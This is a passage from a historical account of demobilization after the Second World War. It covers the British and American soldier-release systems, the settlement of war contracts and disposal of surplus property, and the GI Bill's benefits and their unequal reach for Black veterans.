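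Bevin made some room for economic need by dividing releases into two classes. Most people left in Class A, in the order of their groups, with eight weeks' paid leave and a free choice of job. Class B was for builders and other tradesmen the country urgently needed, plus a few named specialists. A man offered Class B release could refuse it and wait for his turn in Class A. If he accepted, he left early but got only three weeks' leave, had to take the job the Ministry of Labour gave him, and could be recalled if he quit. Officials were to choose men within each trade by age and service as far as possible, and Class B releases could not begin until Class A releases had started.

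A soldier who saw a younger bricklayer go home early under these terms knew that the bricklayer had given up five weeks' paid leave and the right to choose his work. Class B also stayed small, making up 8 percent of the men released by the end of October 1945.

### The American point system

After the First World War the US Army disbanded whole units, which was the simplest course. That would have been much less fair in 1945. The Army had kept its divisions up to strength by sending in individual replacements, so a man who had landed in North Africa in 1942 might be serving beside one who had arrived a month earlier. Yank (1944), the Army's weekly magazine, told soldiers in September 1944 that the Army would choose individuals for discharge rather than units. Soldiers would get no credit for age, a wife or an essential job.

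The Army announced the details in May 1945, just after V-E Day. Each soldier received:

- 1 point for each month in the Army since September 1940
- 1 more point for each month overseas
- 5 points for each campaign star or combat decoration, including the Purple Heart for wounds
- 12 points for each child under 18, up to three children

A man with 85 points could leave the Army unless it needed his skills for the war against Japan. Combat and parenthood counted most, according to *Army Lists Plans For Discharges*, a newspaper report of the announcement.

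Soldiers' views largely determined what earned credit toward discharge. The Army's Research Branch, a group of social scientists, had surveyed soldiers since 1941 about subjects ranging from food to officers. According to a history of the 91st Infantry Division quoted on the website CusterMen, the War Department based the point system on interviews with a representative cross-section of the Army. Some critics have called the system the only major policy decision to come from the surveys, though SSRC's *The American Soldier 40 Years Later* suggests they had wider influence. The surveys also gave the Army a reason to explain its rules. *What the Soldier Thinks*, a digest of the results for officers, listed lack of information among the morale problems that grew as fighting ended in combat zones.

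The British and American systems could rank the same people very differently. Suppose the 22-year-old in the British example had spent two of his four years overseas and earned two campaign stars. He would have 48 + 24 + 10 = 82 American points. If the 40-year-old had spent his single year at home and had two children, he would have 12 + 24 = 36. Britain would put both men in the same group, but in the US Army the younger man would be near the front of the queue, far ahead of the older one.

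The American rule rewarded hardship more directly, but it gave soldiers more to dispute. One child counted for as much as a year in the Army, and for more than two campaigns. Everyone whose unit had taken part in a campaign received a star for it, so a clerk well behind the front could earn as many as a rifleman. In *Bring the Boys Home* (1976), the historian Bert Sharp found that the individual system created more grounds for complaint, even though most servicemen apparently thought it fair.

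### What fairness cost the economy

Both governments gave up some economic benefit to release soldiers in an order the soldiers would accept. In Britain, bombing had destroyed or badly damaged three-quarters of a million homes, and on V-E Day civilian industry had 4 million fewer workers than in 1939. If Britain had released men purely by economic need, it would have started with builders and miners. Instead, most of the first men released were over 35, while many younger workers stayed in the forces.

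Employers and officials kept asking for exceptions. In the United States, the mine workers' union wanted miners released, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia of New York wanted policemen, and college coaches wanted football players. Congress pressed the services to discharge surplus men regardless of their points. Sharp describes the early release of film stars, athletes and politicians' sons who did not qualify, which damaged trust in the system without helping the economy.

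Releasing men in a fair order probably did little economic harm. Workers were so scarce that employers could use almost anyone who came home, so they gained more from faster releases than they would have from an order based on which workers they needed most. If a slump had left eight million Americans unemployed, releasing men by points would have sent many of them home to look for jobs that did not exist. The case for keeping soldiers on Army pay until they had work, which was the idea behind the British scheme of 1917, would then have been stronger. But it would still have left the longest-serving men waiting while others with better contacts went home.

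### How fast the queue moved

Planners in both countries expected to release people slowly, because they expected Japan to fight on after Germany's defeat.

| Plan | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 1943 | No army releases for three months after victory in Europe, then 500,000 every six months | Releases began on June 18, 1945, six weeks after victory |
| Britain, May 1945 | 750,000 releases from all services by the end of the year | About 1.5 million by Christmas |
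| US Army, May 1945 | 1.3 million discharges in twelve months | Army strength fell from 8.3 million to about 1.9 million by June 1946 |

The British total for Christmas is a rough estimate. It is based on a strength of 4.68 million at the beginning of September and the historian Maureen Waller's statement, reported by The Conversation, that the government had released a third of the forces by Christmas.

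British ministers tried not to promise too much. In May 1945 the government told Parliament that the army expected to reach groups in the "middle twenties" by the end of the year. Two weeks later R. A. Butler, who had just succeeded Bevin as minister of labour, said this had gone "a little too far" and that the very early twenties would be safer. He gave a firm expectation only up to mid-August, by which time groups 1 to 11 should be out of the army (Hansard, 1945).

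After Japan surrendered, the war no longer justified releasing men slowly. Ebby Edwards, the president of the Trades Union Congress, warned in September that holding men in the forces indefinitely could bring back the trouble of 1919. The Economist argued that civilians should tell the military how many men it could keep, instead of letting the services decide how many to release. The government sped up releases but kept the same order. Parker takes this as proof that the scheme was well designed, since it was written for the months between the victories over Germany and Japan but served for the whole demobilization.

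The US Army controlled the pace of demobilization by lowering the score a man needed to leave. The score fell from 85 in May to 60 in November and 50 at the end of the year, and in December the Army also began letting men qualify by length of service. Transport limited the pace too. According to the George C. Marshall International Center's *Coming Home*, about 3 million Americans were in Europe in May, and the Army had planned to send roughly a million of them to the Pacific, so ships had to carry some men there while taking others home. After August nearly all of them could go home, and *Postlude to War* describes the capacity of available transport as the only real limit on the pace.

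### The protests of early 1946

By the end of 1945 the Army had sent home most of the men with high scores and was running short of troops for the occupations. On January 4, 1946, the War Department announced that it would cut monthly releases from about 800,000 to 300,000. Soldiers had begun protesting in December, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered*, and the announcement set off much larger demonstrations. Thousands of men in the Philippines demanded to go home, and headquarters staff there used Army mimeograph machines to print letters to the president and Congress. Soldiers also demonstrated in Europe. Sharp describes some of their actions as close to mutiny.

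Their families pressured Congress too. Members received thousands of letters, some with baby pictures, and visits from groups such as the Bring Home Daddy Clubs. Sharp found that little of this pressure was organized, which made it more persuasive because members could see that it came from ordinary voters.

In January 1946 British airmen at the RAF station at Drigh Road in Karachi went on strike over the slow pace of release, and the strikes spread to dozens of stations in India, Ceylon and beyond. Parker's remark that the scheme worked with little criticism therefore needs some qualification. The group order was the same in all three services, but the RAF called groups forward separately for each branch or trade. An airman could therefore have no release date even though a friend with the same group number had already gone home.

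Soldiers could accept the order of release because they could check it. If another man left first, they could usually see why by comparing scores. They could not check the speed of release, which depended on shipping, the size of the occupation forces and decisions that senior officers made in private, so a soldier knew his score but not when the Army would reach it. Soldiers had reasons to defend the published order against requests for exceptions, because moving one man up the queue pushed another back. But they had nothing to lose by demanding faster release, which helped all of them and their families, and few people outside the government had a reason to defend a slower pace.

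In mid-January General Dwight Eisenhower, the new Army chief of staff, gave Congress dates by which men with particular scores or lengths of service would be on their way home. Soldiers now had some of the information they had lacked about the pace of demobilization, but only after they had protested.

According to the publisher's jacket copy for *The American Soldier* (Stouffer, Smith and colleagues, 1949), the Research Branch's account of its wartime work, the point system may have saved the country from a disastrous end to the war. Nobody can test that claim. The comparison with 1919 at least suggests that a fair order of release removed one cause of revolt, though it could not prevent protests about the pace.

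### The cost to military plans

The services had planned to keep a substantial force ready and to replace veterans with newly trained draftees, but the public demanded that veterans come home too quickly for this to be possible. The armed forces shrank from more than 12 million people to about 3 million by mid-1946 and 1.6 million a year later. President Harry Truman said little against the rush at the time but later called it a "disintegration" of the armed forces.

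Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Sharp concluded that the danger to national security was smaller than people feared, because the only plausible threat was the Soviet Union, which was itself demobilizing rapidly and had serious problems at home. Buchanan and Lawlor (2026) argue in *Demobilization, Disintegration, and Mutiny* that the soldiers' rebellion and the rapid release left Washington with very limited military options in China, where civil war was flaring up in the months after Japan's surrender. Both judgments can be right, since a country may have enough troops to be safe from attack but too few to intervene in a civil war overseas.

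## Ending war contracts and freeing the factories

The faster soldiers came home, the sooner civilian employers had to be ready to hire them. But many manufacturers had to wait for the government to settle their war contracts and clear their plants. During the war about 40,000 companies held more than 350,000 contracts directly with the government, according to *Postlude to War*, and their suppliers held many times that number of subcontracts.

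The United States handled the canceled contracts well. It made a much poorer start on selling its surplus property, and its attempt to restart civilian production before the war ended achieved very little.

### From cancellation to settlement

In *Policies and Procedures for the Termination of War Contracts*, Malman described an imaginary company, the ABC Corp., whose war contract was cancelled. Malman ran the legal unit of the Army Ordnance section that handled terminated contracts, and considered the story typical.

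In March 1943 the company, which made metal stampings and machined parts, agreed to produce 2.5 million armor-piercing shot for 37 mm guns. It ordered materials and tools and converted its plant. Its engineer designed an $11,000 machine that cut one operation from 50 minutes to 17 but could be used only for 37 mm shot. By September production was running smoothly. On September 20 a registered letter arrived canceling the contract.

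A clause in the contract allowed the government to end it early. The company had to stop work, place no more orders and cancel its subcontracts. The government owed it the full contract price for finished shot. For the unfinished part, the company and an Army contracting officer would negotiate a fair payment, including some profit. If they could not agree, a formula based on costs would set the amount. The total could not exceed the original contract price.

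The two sides still had to agree on what the half-made shot was worth, who would bear the cost of the special machine and how much the suppliers should get. Meanwhile the company had little cash for other work, because its money was tied up in the shot and the materials. Many firms were in this position. *Outlines of Problems of Conversion From War Production* (1943), a confidential draft by Harry Truman's U.S. Senate committee on the defense program, reported that manufacturers' stocks of half-finished goods had grown from $1.9 billion at the end of 1939 to $4.8 billion in June 1943. The committee expected banks to hesitate to lend to such firms, since some would be solvent only if the government accepted their claims.

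The Contract Settlement Act of July 1944 made settlement rules uniform across the government and set time limits for many of the steps. The U.S. Code's *Termination of War Contracts* (2009) preserves them:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Partial payment or loan while the claim is open | 30 days after the company applies |
| Official review of a settlement above $50,000 | 30 days, after which it counts as approved |
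| Removal of unwanted materials and government machines | 60 days after the company asks |
| Written decision if the two sides cannot agree | 90 days after the company demands one |
| Payment of at least 90 percent of the amount in that decision | 30 days after the decision |

Before reaching a settlement, a company could normally receive a partial payment covering the full price of its finished goods and 90 percent of what it had spent on materials, labor and factory overhead for unfinished work. A firm with $100,000 worth of finished shot and $200,000 of such costs could receive $280,000. It could also take out a termination loan from its own bank, and the government would guarantee the bank against loss. A company that overstated its claim to get this money had to pay a penalty of 6 percent of the overstatement.

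To clear its floor, the company listed the materials and machines it wanted the government to remove. If the government did not remove them within 60 days, the company could store them at the government's risk and expense. Truman's committee had pointed out that firms needed this right because they could not move government property without permission. When they converted to war work, they had moved their own machines out at once, sometimes into the open air.

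Once both sides agreed to a settlement, it was final, with few exceptions apart from fraud. A board of at least three officials reviewed the larger settlements, but only to check that the total was reasonable. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, could examine a settlement only after it was final, and only for fraud. If it suspected fraud, it sent the case to the Justice Department, according to the U.S. Code (1997).

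### Why Congress put speed first

Companies had bad memories of the previous war. Steinmeyer (1969), in *Disposition of Surplus War Property*, describes government goods left in private plants after 1918 and claims that officials paid slowly or refused to pay. Some of the resulting lawsuits had only recently ended when Truman's committee wrote in 1943.

Lindsay Warren, the comptroller general and head of the General Accounting Office, was the main opponent of quick settlement. In September 1943 he wrote to Senator Murray that the contracting agencies would waste untold sums if they settled claims themselves. According to Gross, in *The Role of Congress in Contract Termination*, Warren also submitted a bill that would have given the comptroller general full authority over final settlements.

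Warren described a contractor who won praise in the press for a generous gift to charity, then charged it to the government with an Army officer's approval. He thought officers who accepted meals and drinks from contractors became too liberal with public money, and he warned Congress that the Army's rules gave fraud "a grand cover" (*U.S. War Contracts*, a 1943 report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion).

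Gross, who directed the staff of a Senate subcommittee on war contracts, thought negotiation and audit overlapped, because a negotiator has to check facts and follow rules and an auditor has to use judgment about which costs to allow. Gross expected clear standards at the start to protect the Treasury better than many reviewers at the end. Another, practical reason to limit the audit was that contracting officers would hesitate to agree to anything if another agency could reopen the settlement years later, and firms could not safely spend money that the government might take back.

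Congress accepted that it would overpay some contractors in order to get factories working sooner. In August 1949 Warren reported $6.28 million in improper payments "induced by fraud", according to a news report, *Shocking Fraud In U.S. War Contracts*. That was about 0.01 percent of the $64 billion in contracts that the government had canceled by the end of 1945. But Warren had looked only at a sample, and he declined to estimate the total. Fraud a hundred times as large would still have been about 1 percent of the canceled contracts, not counting honest overpayments.

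### Practice before the rush

By November 1943, the Army and Navy had already canceled about $8 billion in contracts, considerably more than the total at the end of the First World War. These early cancellations gave officials nearly two years of practice. The Army issued detailed rules in August 1943. In January 1944, after more than a year of discussion, all the buying agencies got a single termination clause for new contracts, which could also replace the clauses in old ones.

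The Army later found a way to do much of the settlement work before it canceled a contract. Brigadier General Albert Browning tested it on about 15 companies, which filled out the forms and agreed on costs and profits as if their contracts had already ended. According to TIME's *Transition Turn on the Heat*, Studebaker found that $1,061,000 worth of materials on one contract would fetch only scrap value, and offered $15,590 for them. When the cancellation came, Studebaker would send a check, push the materials aside and start preparing to make cars about 30 days sooner than it otherwise could. Browning feared the plan had come too late to help much when Germany fell.

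The Office of Contract Settlement, which the 1944 act created, also trained people in government and industry. According to *Compensation for Terminated Fixed-Price Supply War Contracts* (Feldman 1945), the office's director told Congress that the agencies could not do the job alone, because contractors had to know how to prepare their own claims and process those of their suppliers. Training both groups was sensible, since even a trained Army negotiator could not settle a claim until the company's bookkeeper had finished it.

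In August 1945 the War Department alone canceled 70,848 contracts. By the end of the year, agencies had settled all but 52,000 of the 303,000 contracts canceled since the start of the war. The settled contracts made up 83 percent of the total number but not quite half of the total value, because many of the largest and hardest cases remained.

A company with an interim payment and a cleared factory floor could start civilian production while its claim was still in dispute, so the settlement figures matter less than they seem to. Fewer than 6 percent of requests to clear a plant took more than 60 days, and the shortage of storage space that officials had expected did not occur. Partial payments, guaranteed loans and other advances stood at $2.5 billion at the end of 1945, which was small compared with the $30 billion or more in unsettled contracts. *Postlude to War* concludes that this finance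 was more than adequate. That is probably true of industry as a whole, but the total could also be low partly because some small firms needed loans and failed to get them.

### Surplus property

Once the government had taken its goods out of a factory, it had to decide what to do with them. According to Steinmeyer, estimates of the eventual surplus ran as high as $100 billion. The property ranged from shoelaces to steel mills and included about $15 billion worth of war plants, which added roughly a quarter to the country's prewar industrial capacity.

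After the First World War, the Army sold its surplus by sealed bid, auction, mail order and through 77 shops of its own. It held back sales for five months to protect ordinary trade, then pushed them, then cut them back, and finally sold the goods at low prices in 1921. Roosevelt tried to avoid similar confusion by appointing an administrator, Will Clayton, in February 1944.

The draft bill Clayton sent Congress in June, which appears in the U.S. Congress' *Post-War Economic Policy and Planning* (1944), listed seven objectives for the sales. These included helping industry reconvert, increasing employment, strengthening small business, avoiding upsetting markets and bringing in as much money as possible. These aims often conflicted. A single large buyer might pay the most for a thousand trucks, while selling them one at a time would help more small businesses but take longer. Truman's committee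 had noted a similar difficulty with plants. If the government asked too much, nobody would buy them and the jobs would disappear, but if it asked too little, it would be giving a gift to a favored corporation.

Clayton asked Congress to state its aims and let the administrator choose the method. Any compulsory rule would apply to every sale in every office, so he suggested testing each proposed rule against goods as different as sleeping bags in Alaska, transport aircraft, half-finished cloth and ten million pounds of foreign wool. He warned against offering goods to one group after another before the public could buy. He argued that charging a deserving group a low price gave away public money, and that Congress could do this more fairly through a separate law.

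The Surplus Property Act of October 3, 1944 largely ignored this advice. Federal agencies had first claim on the goods, followed by state and local governments and nonprofit institutions, and then by veterans, farmers and small businesses. Land had a separate ranking that included former owners and tenants. To guard against monopoly, the act required the attorney general to approve the sale of plants worth more than $10 million. It also limited leases on plants that had cost $5 million or more to five years, a short time for a company that had to pay to convert the plant.

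Congress also replaced the single administrator with a three-member board, a compromise between the House, which wanted one person in charge, and the Senate, which wanted five or eight. Clayton called the arrangement unworkable and resigned. Disagreements among the members delayed policies the selling agencies needed. The board's chairman, former senator Guy Gillette, left after six months and recommended a single administrator. Congress restored one in 1945. That year, responsibility for selling consumer goods moved from the Treasury to the Commerce Department and then to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's lending agency.

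By the end of 1945 the selling agencies had received $12.9 billion worth of property and sold $2.9 billion of it. About a third of what remained was aircraft that nobody would buy. Leaving out those aircraft raises the share sold from 22 percent to about 30 percent. Most of the work was still ahead, because officials expected another $33 billion worth of property in 1946.

The delay did less harm to reconversion than the figures suggest, because most of these goods, such as trucks in Army depots, no longer kept factories from making civilian products. But goods were scarce in the winter of 1945, and useful items sat in storage while people were trying to buy them.

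### Donald Nelson and the idle plants

Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, wanted to lift some of the board's limits on civilian production before victory. Officials commonly expected war production to fall by about 35 percent when Germany was defeated. If the plants released at that point could start civilian work at once, fewer people would be unemployed when Japan surrendered.

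Nelson's plan, announced in June 1944, let manufacturers build one working model of any product they intended to sell after the war, buy machine tools for civilian production, and use aluminum and magnesium for essential goods where workers were available. The most contentious part was *spot authorization*. The board's regional offices would allow individual plants to make civilian goods from available materials, after consulting local officials of the War Manpower Commission, which allocated workers.

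Military leaders objected strongly. Monthly munitions output had never reached its scheduled level, and would not until March 1945. They argued that workers who saw civilian factories reopening might leave war plants for secure peacetime jobs, and that the Army might need a reconverted plant again. Nelson's staff answered that the Army was well supplied. Both sides could be right about the facts, since the Army could have enough munitions even when output fell short of the schedule.

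James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, approved the plan but delayed spot authorization until August 15 and required proof that workers were available, which allowed the manpower commission to block any application. The military then asked Roosevelt to remove Nelson, who agreed to go on a special mission to China. Nelson's deputy Charles Wilson, who had opposed the plan, resigned soon afterward. Nelson's successor, Julius Krug, kept the program and announced the first authorizations in early September.

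The German counterattack in December then did more to stop the program than the change of leadership had. It raised the demand for munitions, and the program practically ceased in every labor market until the following April. The whole effort increased civilian output very little, according to *Postlude to War*, though the preparations probably helped companies start faster after Japan surrendered.

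Nelson's plan also depended on which contracts the government canceled. In the spring of 1944, fairly small cuts in war orders could have freed every maker of consumer durables from war work, but only if the cuts fell on those companies. Procurement officers preferred to cancel contracts with the most expensive or least satisfactory producers, and a cut at a government-owned shell plant did not free a factory to make refrigerators. From June 1944, a committee that included the procurement agencies reviewed proposed cuts, but its members still had to weigh the cost of weapons against the supply of workers and the chance to restart civilian production.

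### Why one task went better than the others

Contract settlement was easier than surplus disposal or resuming civilian production because most people wanted the government to pay quickly. Companies wanted their money, the Army wanted to close its accounts, and Congress wanted the factories to start hiring, although Warren disputed the safeguards. The surplus agencies, by contrast, had to serve buyers with competing claims on the same goods, and Nelson and the generals disagreed about whether civilian production should resume at all.

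But agreement was not enough. Companies had wanted prompt payment in 1918 too, and some waited years for it. By 1945, however, officials were better prepared, with a standard clause and staff who had already worked through many thousands of cancellations. Interim finance also made delays less damaging, because a company could get most of its money while the accountants finished their work. Surplus sales allowed no similar partial relief, since a veteran waiting to buy a truck could not use part of it in the meantime.

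The surplus agencies also had some preparation, since Clayton's office began work a year and a half before Japan surrendered. But Congress changed the rules and the leadership while the staff were still learning the job. Their task was also harder than the contract officers', who could start from a price and a set of accounts. Surplus property was scattered all over the world, and officials often had to find out what they owned before they could sell it. Clearer aims would have helped, but some of the surplus, such as used bombers, would still have had little value.

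### Whether large companies gained most

Critics charged that quick settlement helped the companies that already had accountants and good relations with the Army. Gross compared the path of a supplier's claim to a bucket brigade. A small firm in Peoria might send its claim to another supplier in Hartford, which would check it and pass it to the main contractor in Philadelphia to be checked again. If either company closed, the small firm could be left with nobody to pay it.

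Loans presented a similar problem. Under the wartime program of guaranteed bank loans, which Congress was considering as a model for termination loans, 90 percent of the money authorized was in loans of more than $1 million and 0.2 percent was in loans under $100,000. Large contracts required larger loans, but Gross also found that banks imposed harsh terms on borrowers whose accounts did not impress them, including the assignment of life insurance policies.

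The Contract Settlement Act answered several of these complaints. It gave subcontractors the same right to fair compensation as main contractors, and agencies could pay them directly. In hardship cases, an agency could pay a supplier even if the supplier's share had already gone to another company. Partial payments reduced the need for bank loans. But agencies could skip their review of supplier settlements when they considered the main contractor reliable, which saved time and probably favored established companies.

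The stronger complaint was about the war plants. Steinmeyer saw reconversion policy as a large step toward military and big-business control of the economy, and traced the problem to 1940. The government built plants and leased them to large manufacturers, often with an option to buy when the war ended. A company already running a plant, with trained workers and such an option, had an obvious advantage over a newcomer. Steinmeyer cites a journalist's finding that the fifty largest corporations received three-quarters of the first $10 billion in war contracts.

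In *Planning for Peace*, Cain and Neumann (1981) found evidence that the Surplus Property Act did not reduce industrial concentration, despite its rules favoring small firms. But they did not think war made concentration inevitable. They argued that a government with such social aims should pursue them when it builds up war production, while it is still choosing who gets the contracts and plants, although this would cost substantially more. By 1945 an official selling a steel mill could choose among the bidders, but few small businesses could afford to run one.

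## Income, training and job placement for people between jobs

In June and July 1944, Congress passed the GI Bill for returning veterans and the Contract Settlement Act for companies with canceled war orders. It never passed a comparable law for civilians who lost their jobs in war plants. An unemployed veteran in 1946 could claim up to a year of federal payments, several years of free education and help with a mortgage. Laid-off munitions workers had to rely on state unemployment insurance, which did not cover some workers.

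### What a veteran could claim

In 1943, the NRPB's conference proposed paid furloughs and unemployment insurance for veterans. The American Legion, an organization of First World War veterans, then campaigned for a much larger package. Its local posts pressed both Democrats and Republicans to pass it, according to the political scientist Suzanne Mettler, and 79 of the 96 senators sponsored the Senate bill. The terms below come from the Social Security Administration's *The G. I. Bill of Rights* (1944), and the figures on use come from *World War II Service and the GI Bill* (Collins and Zimran, 2024).

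| Benefit | Terms in the 1944 act | Share of veterans who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Readjustment allowance | $20 a week for up to 52 weeks | 58% |
| Education and training | Up to $500 a year for tuition and books, plus $50 a month to live on, or $75 with dependents | 51% |
| Loan guarantee | Half of a loan for a home, farm or business, up to $2,000 | 28% (home loans, by 1955) |

The *readjustment allowance* was a weekly payment to unemployed veterans. Veterans earned eight weeks of payments for each of their first three months of service and four weeks for each later month, so ten months of service was enough for the 52-week maximum (3 × 8 + 7 × 4). Claimants had to register with a public employment office, keep reporting to it, and be able and available to work.

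Veterans with part-time jobs could earn $3 a week before their $20 weekly allowance began to fall. Each further dollar of wages reduced the allowance by a dollar, so someone who earned $12 received $11 ($20 − $12 + $3), for a total of $23. The reduction gave veterans little reason to take a few hours' work. For veterans who ran a farm or business, the government topped up net earnings to $100 a month. This was the country's first attempt to help self-employed people in this way, according to the American Historical Association's *Why Do We Have a Social Security Law?* (1946).

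Any veteran with 90 days' service could get a year of education or training, and those who had served longer could get up to four years. The tuition payment covered even Harvard's fees (Bound and Turner 1999, *Going to War and Going to College*). In December 1945 Congress raised the living payment to $65 a month, or $90 with dependents, and removed restrictions on older veterans. A single student still received less to live on than an unemployed veteran, who got $20 a week, or about $87 a month.

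Under the loan program, a veteran had to find a willing lender, and the government then promised to cover part of the loan if the veteran failed to repay. It capped the interest rate at 4 percent and paid the first year's interest on the guaranteed part. Congress doubled the maximum guarantee to $4,000 in 1945.

The act put a veterans' employment representative in each state to work with the US Employment Service in helping veterans find work. Former employers also had to offer veterans their old position or a similar one, provided the veterans were still qualified and applied within 40 days of leaving the forces. Congress had given local draft boards the task of helping veterans reclaim their jobs.

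The right to return to a previous job was most useful to older men with an established employer. It did nothing for someone who had gone into the Army straight from school, and little for someone whose employer had closed. Younger veterans were more likely to use the education benefits. By 1955, 60 percent of veterans who had left the forces before the age of 25 had used them, compared with 25 percent of those who had left at 35 or older.

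### From unemployment payments to schooling

In 1946 the government spent most of its money for returning veterans on readjustment allowances and *mustering-out pay*, a separate payment of up to $300 on discharge. From 1947 the largest share went to education and training. Congress had prepared for a slump, and when jobs turned out to be plentiful, the GI Bill became mainly an education program.

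About half of all veterans eventually enrolled in education or training, more than most people had expected. *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (Turner and Bound, 2002) cites a 1944 Army survey in which only 7 percent of enlisted men planned further education or training before they heard about the benefits. After the announcement, 29 percent of white and 43 percent of Black enlisted men said they were definitely interested.

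Congress knew the program would be expensive. The Senate Finance Committee's *Providing Federal Government Aid for the Readjustment in Civilian Life* (1944) called it part of the "bare bones necessary cost of the war". The committee expected the benefits to help veterans more than a cash bonus would, and to cost the government less. Veterans of the First World War had received bonuses totaling $3.8 billion in the 1930s. By early 1950 the Veterans' Administration (VA) was paying about $2.5 billion a year for education alone. The committee may still have been right about the cost, because a bonus for 16 million people would have cost much more than the earlier one.

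Some officials worried that the allowance would encourage idleness. Veterans called it the "52-20 club", and one in eight was receiving it in September 1946, according to the news report *One vet out of eight belongs to 52-20 jobless pay club* (1946). General Graves Erskine, who had taken over the Retraining and Reemployment Administration, feared that men who could get jobs were losing seniority and experience and might become "loafers". More than 43,000 veterans had used up all 52 weeks. That was a small number, but most veterans had been out of the forces for less than a year, so it was too early to tell how many would eventually do so.

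The larger waste was in training. *Blindly Discriminating* (Althoff and Szerman, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that more than 5,600 of the 8,800 approved for-profit schools below college level had opened since 1944. The VA paid fees directly to the school, so a school could make money by enrolling many veterans and teaching them very little. Auditors in 1949 questioned payments to 65 percent of vocational schools. A House committee later concluded that the college program had run much more smoothly than vocational training, where most of the waste and fraud occurred.

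Colleges already had teachers, examinations and reputations to protect, but the government depended on state agencies to decide which new trade schools to approve. Congress had provided billions of dollars for training without making sure that anyone could check its quality.

### How much the GI Bill raised education

College enrollment rose from 1.3 million in 1939 to more than 2 million in 1946, and veterans made up about 70 percent of the men enrolled. But many of them would have gone to college several years earlier without the war. Comparing veterans with other men is also misleading, because the military turned away many people who could not read or were in poor health.

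Bound and Turner avoided this problem by comparing men born at slightly different times. More than three-quarters of white men born between 1920 and mid-1926 served in the war. The share then fell steeply, because men born after the third quarter of 1927 turned 18 after Japan's surrender. If the GI Bill increased education, college completion should fall below its long-run trend for men who were just too young to serve. Suppose the share of veterans drops by 50 percentage points from one group to the next, and college completion drops 2 percentage points below trend. The effect per veteran would then be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 percentage points.

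Bound and Turner's lowest estimate of the increase in college completion for white men born between 1923 and 1928 was 4 percentage points. This is probably too low, because many of the younger men later served in the Korean War and received similar benefits. After allowing for this, Bound and Turner preferred an estimate of 5 to 6 points, along with an increase of about a quarter of a year of college. A simple comparison of veterans with nonveterans gave 8 points, which they treated as the upper limit.

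The economist Marcus Stanley started with the Korean War GI Bill, which excluded men who joined after January 1955, and compared veterans who had education benefits with veterans who did not. For World War II, Stanley compared younger veterans with older ones, who were less likely to return to school. Stanley called the effect on college completion "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Collins and Zimran report it as a gain of 4 to 7 percentage points for men born in the mid-1920s, mostly among those from better-off families.

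Althoff and Szerman reached a higher estimate by comparing men born just before and just after mid-1927. White men old enough to serve were 16.7 percentage points more likely to be veterans of either war than those born too late, and 1.6 points more likely to have finished college. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the combined effect of service and the GI Bill, which raised a veteran's chance of finishing college by about 9.5 points. About 9 percent of the white men born too late had a degree, so the chance roughly doubled for the men this method measures.

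The effect of the GI Bill is hard to separate from that of military service because only men and women who had served could get the benefits. Stanley separated the two only for the Korean War, by comparing veterans with and without benefits. Althoff and Szerman applied their method to the First World War, whose veterans received no comparable education benefits, and found no similar gain. This suggests that the GI Bill, rather than service itself, sent more white men through college. These studies are most informative about men who were young when the war ended, but most veterans were older. Collins and Zimran included the older men by matching the records of about 1.7 million men in the 1940 and 1950 censuses. By 1950, younger white veterans had gained about 0.4 of a school grade over similar nonveterans, and older white veterans about 0.2. The younger veterans also earned slightly more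 than similar nonveterans, by less than 5 percent, while the older ones had no clear advantage in pay or occupation.

These gains are worthwhile but far from the social transformation that politicians have often credited to the GI Bill. Collins and Zimran also cite research by the economist Daniel Fetter, who found that the bill's home loans helped veterans buy homes sooner but did not raise the share who eventually owned one.

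### Black veterans and local control

The GI Bill did not mention race, but Congress barred federal officials from supervising state education agencies or schools. State and local officials therefore decided much of what a veteran could get, and in the South those officials enforced segregation. The political scientist Ira Katznelson argued in 2005 that perhaps nothing did more than the GI Bill to widen the racial gap in postwar America.

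Critics of this view point out that Black veterans used the benefits about as often as white veterans. Black veterans who bought a home also used VA loans at almost the same rate as white veterans who did (43 and 44 percent), according to the 1979 survey that Collins and Zimran analyzed. But only 66 percent of Black veterans had ever bought a home, compared with 89 percent of white veterans. Among those who used the education benefits, 22 percent of Black veterans and 44 percent of white veterans studied at college level. Black men were also less likely to be eligible, because the segregated forces had taken fewer of them.

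Black veterans' educational gains depended heavily on where they were born. Turner and Bound applied the birth-date method separately to men born inside and outside the Deep South, Virginia and North Carolina. Service and the GI Bill raised college completion among Black men born outside those states by 6 to 8 percentage points, at least as much as among white men. For Black men born in those states, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

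Turner and Bound attribute much of this to a shortage of college places. About 100 colleges in the South admitted Black students, and nearly all were small. A survey of 21 of them found that they turned away 55 percent of veteran applicants for lack of space, compared with about 28 percent nationally. Grants that students can use at any college help them little if the colleges that would admit them are full.

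Althoff and Szerman found no college gain for Black veterans but a 36-point rise in vocational training, which did not raise Black men's earnings. They blame officials more than a shortage of college places, citing historical accounts of VA counselors who refused to send Black veterans to college. They ruled out college capacity as the explanation because the result was almost the same in areas with many Black colleges nearby as in areas with few.

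That last test is weaker than it looks, since living near a college does not help if the college has no room. The estimate of no college gain is also imprecise, with a margin of error that allows an increase of almost 5 points, more than the share of Black men of that age who had a degree. The census question on vocational training included courses in the armed forces, so some of the 36-point rise may have come from military training. Stronger evidence of steering is that the increase in vocational training was concentrated in seven states with a record of fraud cases against training schools, and was close to zero elsewhere.

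Discrimination affected the other benefits too. In March 1946, only 6 of Atlanta's 246 on-the-job training programs for veterans had any Black participants. Across twelve southern states, Black veterans held 7,700 of 102,200 such places, although they made up about a third of the region's veterans. Claimants of the allowance had to be available for work, and according to Blakemore, a writer for History.com, officials cut off Black veterans who turned down any available job, even one that paid less than they could live on.

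Eden (2023) helps reconcile the two sides of this debate. The government spent, if anything, slightly more on benefits for Black veterans, but the benefits were worth less to them. Eden measured that worth by how much cash a veteran would have accepted instead. A year at a sham trade school might cost the government $500, but a veteran would have given it up for much less. An interim study from Brandeis University put the cash value of Black veterans' benefits at 40 percent of the value for white veterans. So Katznelson's critics are right that Black veterans took part in large numbers, but even equal participation did not give them the opportunities white veterans had.

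### The help civilians did not get

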